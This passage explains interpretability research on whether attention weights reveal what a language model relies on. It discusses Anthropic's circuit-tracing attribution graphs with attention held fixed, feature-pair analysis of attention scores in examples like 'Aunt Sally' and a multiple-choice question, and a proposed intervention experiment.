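The test averages attention over all layers and heads, which could hide a few informative heads. It also removes words from the input, which changes every layer at once. A high win rate shows that attention tends to go to words the prediction depends on, but not that the prediction depends on them because the model attended to them. Those words could influence the output by other routes.

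### Circuit tracing with attention held fixed

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes an attempt by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic to map the whole route from input to output. They first replace the MLPs with a network of "features", units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something recognisable, such as a city or the start of an acronym. For one prompt, they then fix the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values from the original run. They also add correction terms for errors in the replacement, so the output on that prompt is exactly the same as the original model's.

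Fixing the attention weights and LayerNorm's scaling factors makes the effects of features on each other linear. If one feature is active at "Sally" and another at the end of the text, the effect of the first on the second is the first feature's activation times a constant. The input to each feature is the sum of such effects. Researchers can draw these effects as a graph and trace the answer back to the words.

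The graphs predict real interventions moderately well. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in an 18-layer model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. Predictions were good one layer after a change but much worse several layers later. They suspect that the fixed divisors are one reason the predicted effect sizes are wrong, which fits the self-repair results. In the most systematic of these comparisons, they also kept attention fixed in the original model, as the graphs do, so some of the agreement is a result of the test's design.

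An attribution graph that holds attention fixed can't explain why the model attended where it did. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice example about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

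### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. An attention score multiplies one vector by another, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs. With $x_i=\sum_a p_a f_a$ at the attending token and $x_j=\sum_b r_b f_b$ at the other,

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}p_a\,r_b\,\frac{f_aW_QW_K^{\top}f_b^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} ,$$

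apart from bias and error terms. Each term says how much one feature at the attending token and one at the attended token raise or lower the score. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 terms, but the researchers can sort them and inspect the largest. They also calculate how much each head carries along each connection in the graph, to know which heads to inspect.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads matched a feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally" with features at the second "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed the name feature from what those heads used to compute their scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect another case of self-repair, this time in the attention weights, with later heads taking over when some heads stop attending, because holding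 the attention of all other heads fixed more than halved the number they had to change.

In the multiple-choice example, heads at the end of the prompt responded to a "correct answer" feature at the tokens of option B. Suppressing that feature at B and adding it at A or C changed the answer to that option. In another example, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and others did so when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads weakened this attention in the first group, strengthened it in the second, and changed the answer from yes to no.

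These experiments come closer than any others in this debate to showing that a model attended to a token for a particular reason and that its answer depended on it. They are still case studies on prompts that the researchers chose, and the researchers often pushed features hard enough to force a change. The method also explains attention scores, not attention weights. A token with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the only other token has a score of 0, but 5% if the other token has a score of 6. Explaining the weight therefore requires knowing why the other token scored as it did, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that matter for this.

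### What an intervention can establish

Blocking a connection can show that the output depended on it for a given text, when the rest of the network was free to respond. If the output hardly changes, the connection may have been unused, or another head, another route or LayerNorm's divisor may have compensated. Deleting words only supports claims about the words, so an experiment must change what a head attends to without changing the text to support a claim about attention.

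Freezing partly answers the objection by Grimsley and colleagues, because software can hold the divisors and all other attention weights at their original values. But the model may never produce that combination of values on real text, so its response may not reveal much about how it normally works.

A decisive test would have to separate these possibilities. Researchers could record the attention weight and the length of the contribution for every connection to the last token in several hundred ordinary texts. They would then cut each connection in two ways, with the mask and by setting the value vector to 0. They would make each cut once with the LayerNorm divisors and the other heads' attention held fixed, and once with both free to change. As a baseline, they would compare any connection that stands out in a heat map with randomly chosen connections of equal weight from the same layers.

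If the attention weights predicted the size of the effects in all four versions, heat maps would be a good guide to what the model relied on. If only the contributions predicted it, the weights would need correcting. An effect that appeared only when everything else was held fixed would mean that the model used the connection but could do without it.

Cutting connections can only show that the model needed them. Researchers should therefore also redirect attention, as in the multiple-choice example, after writing down which answer they expect. Correctly predicting the new answer on texts they hadn't selected would be much stronger evidence than making the original answer less likely.
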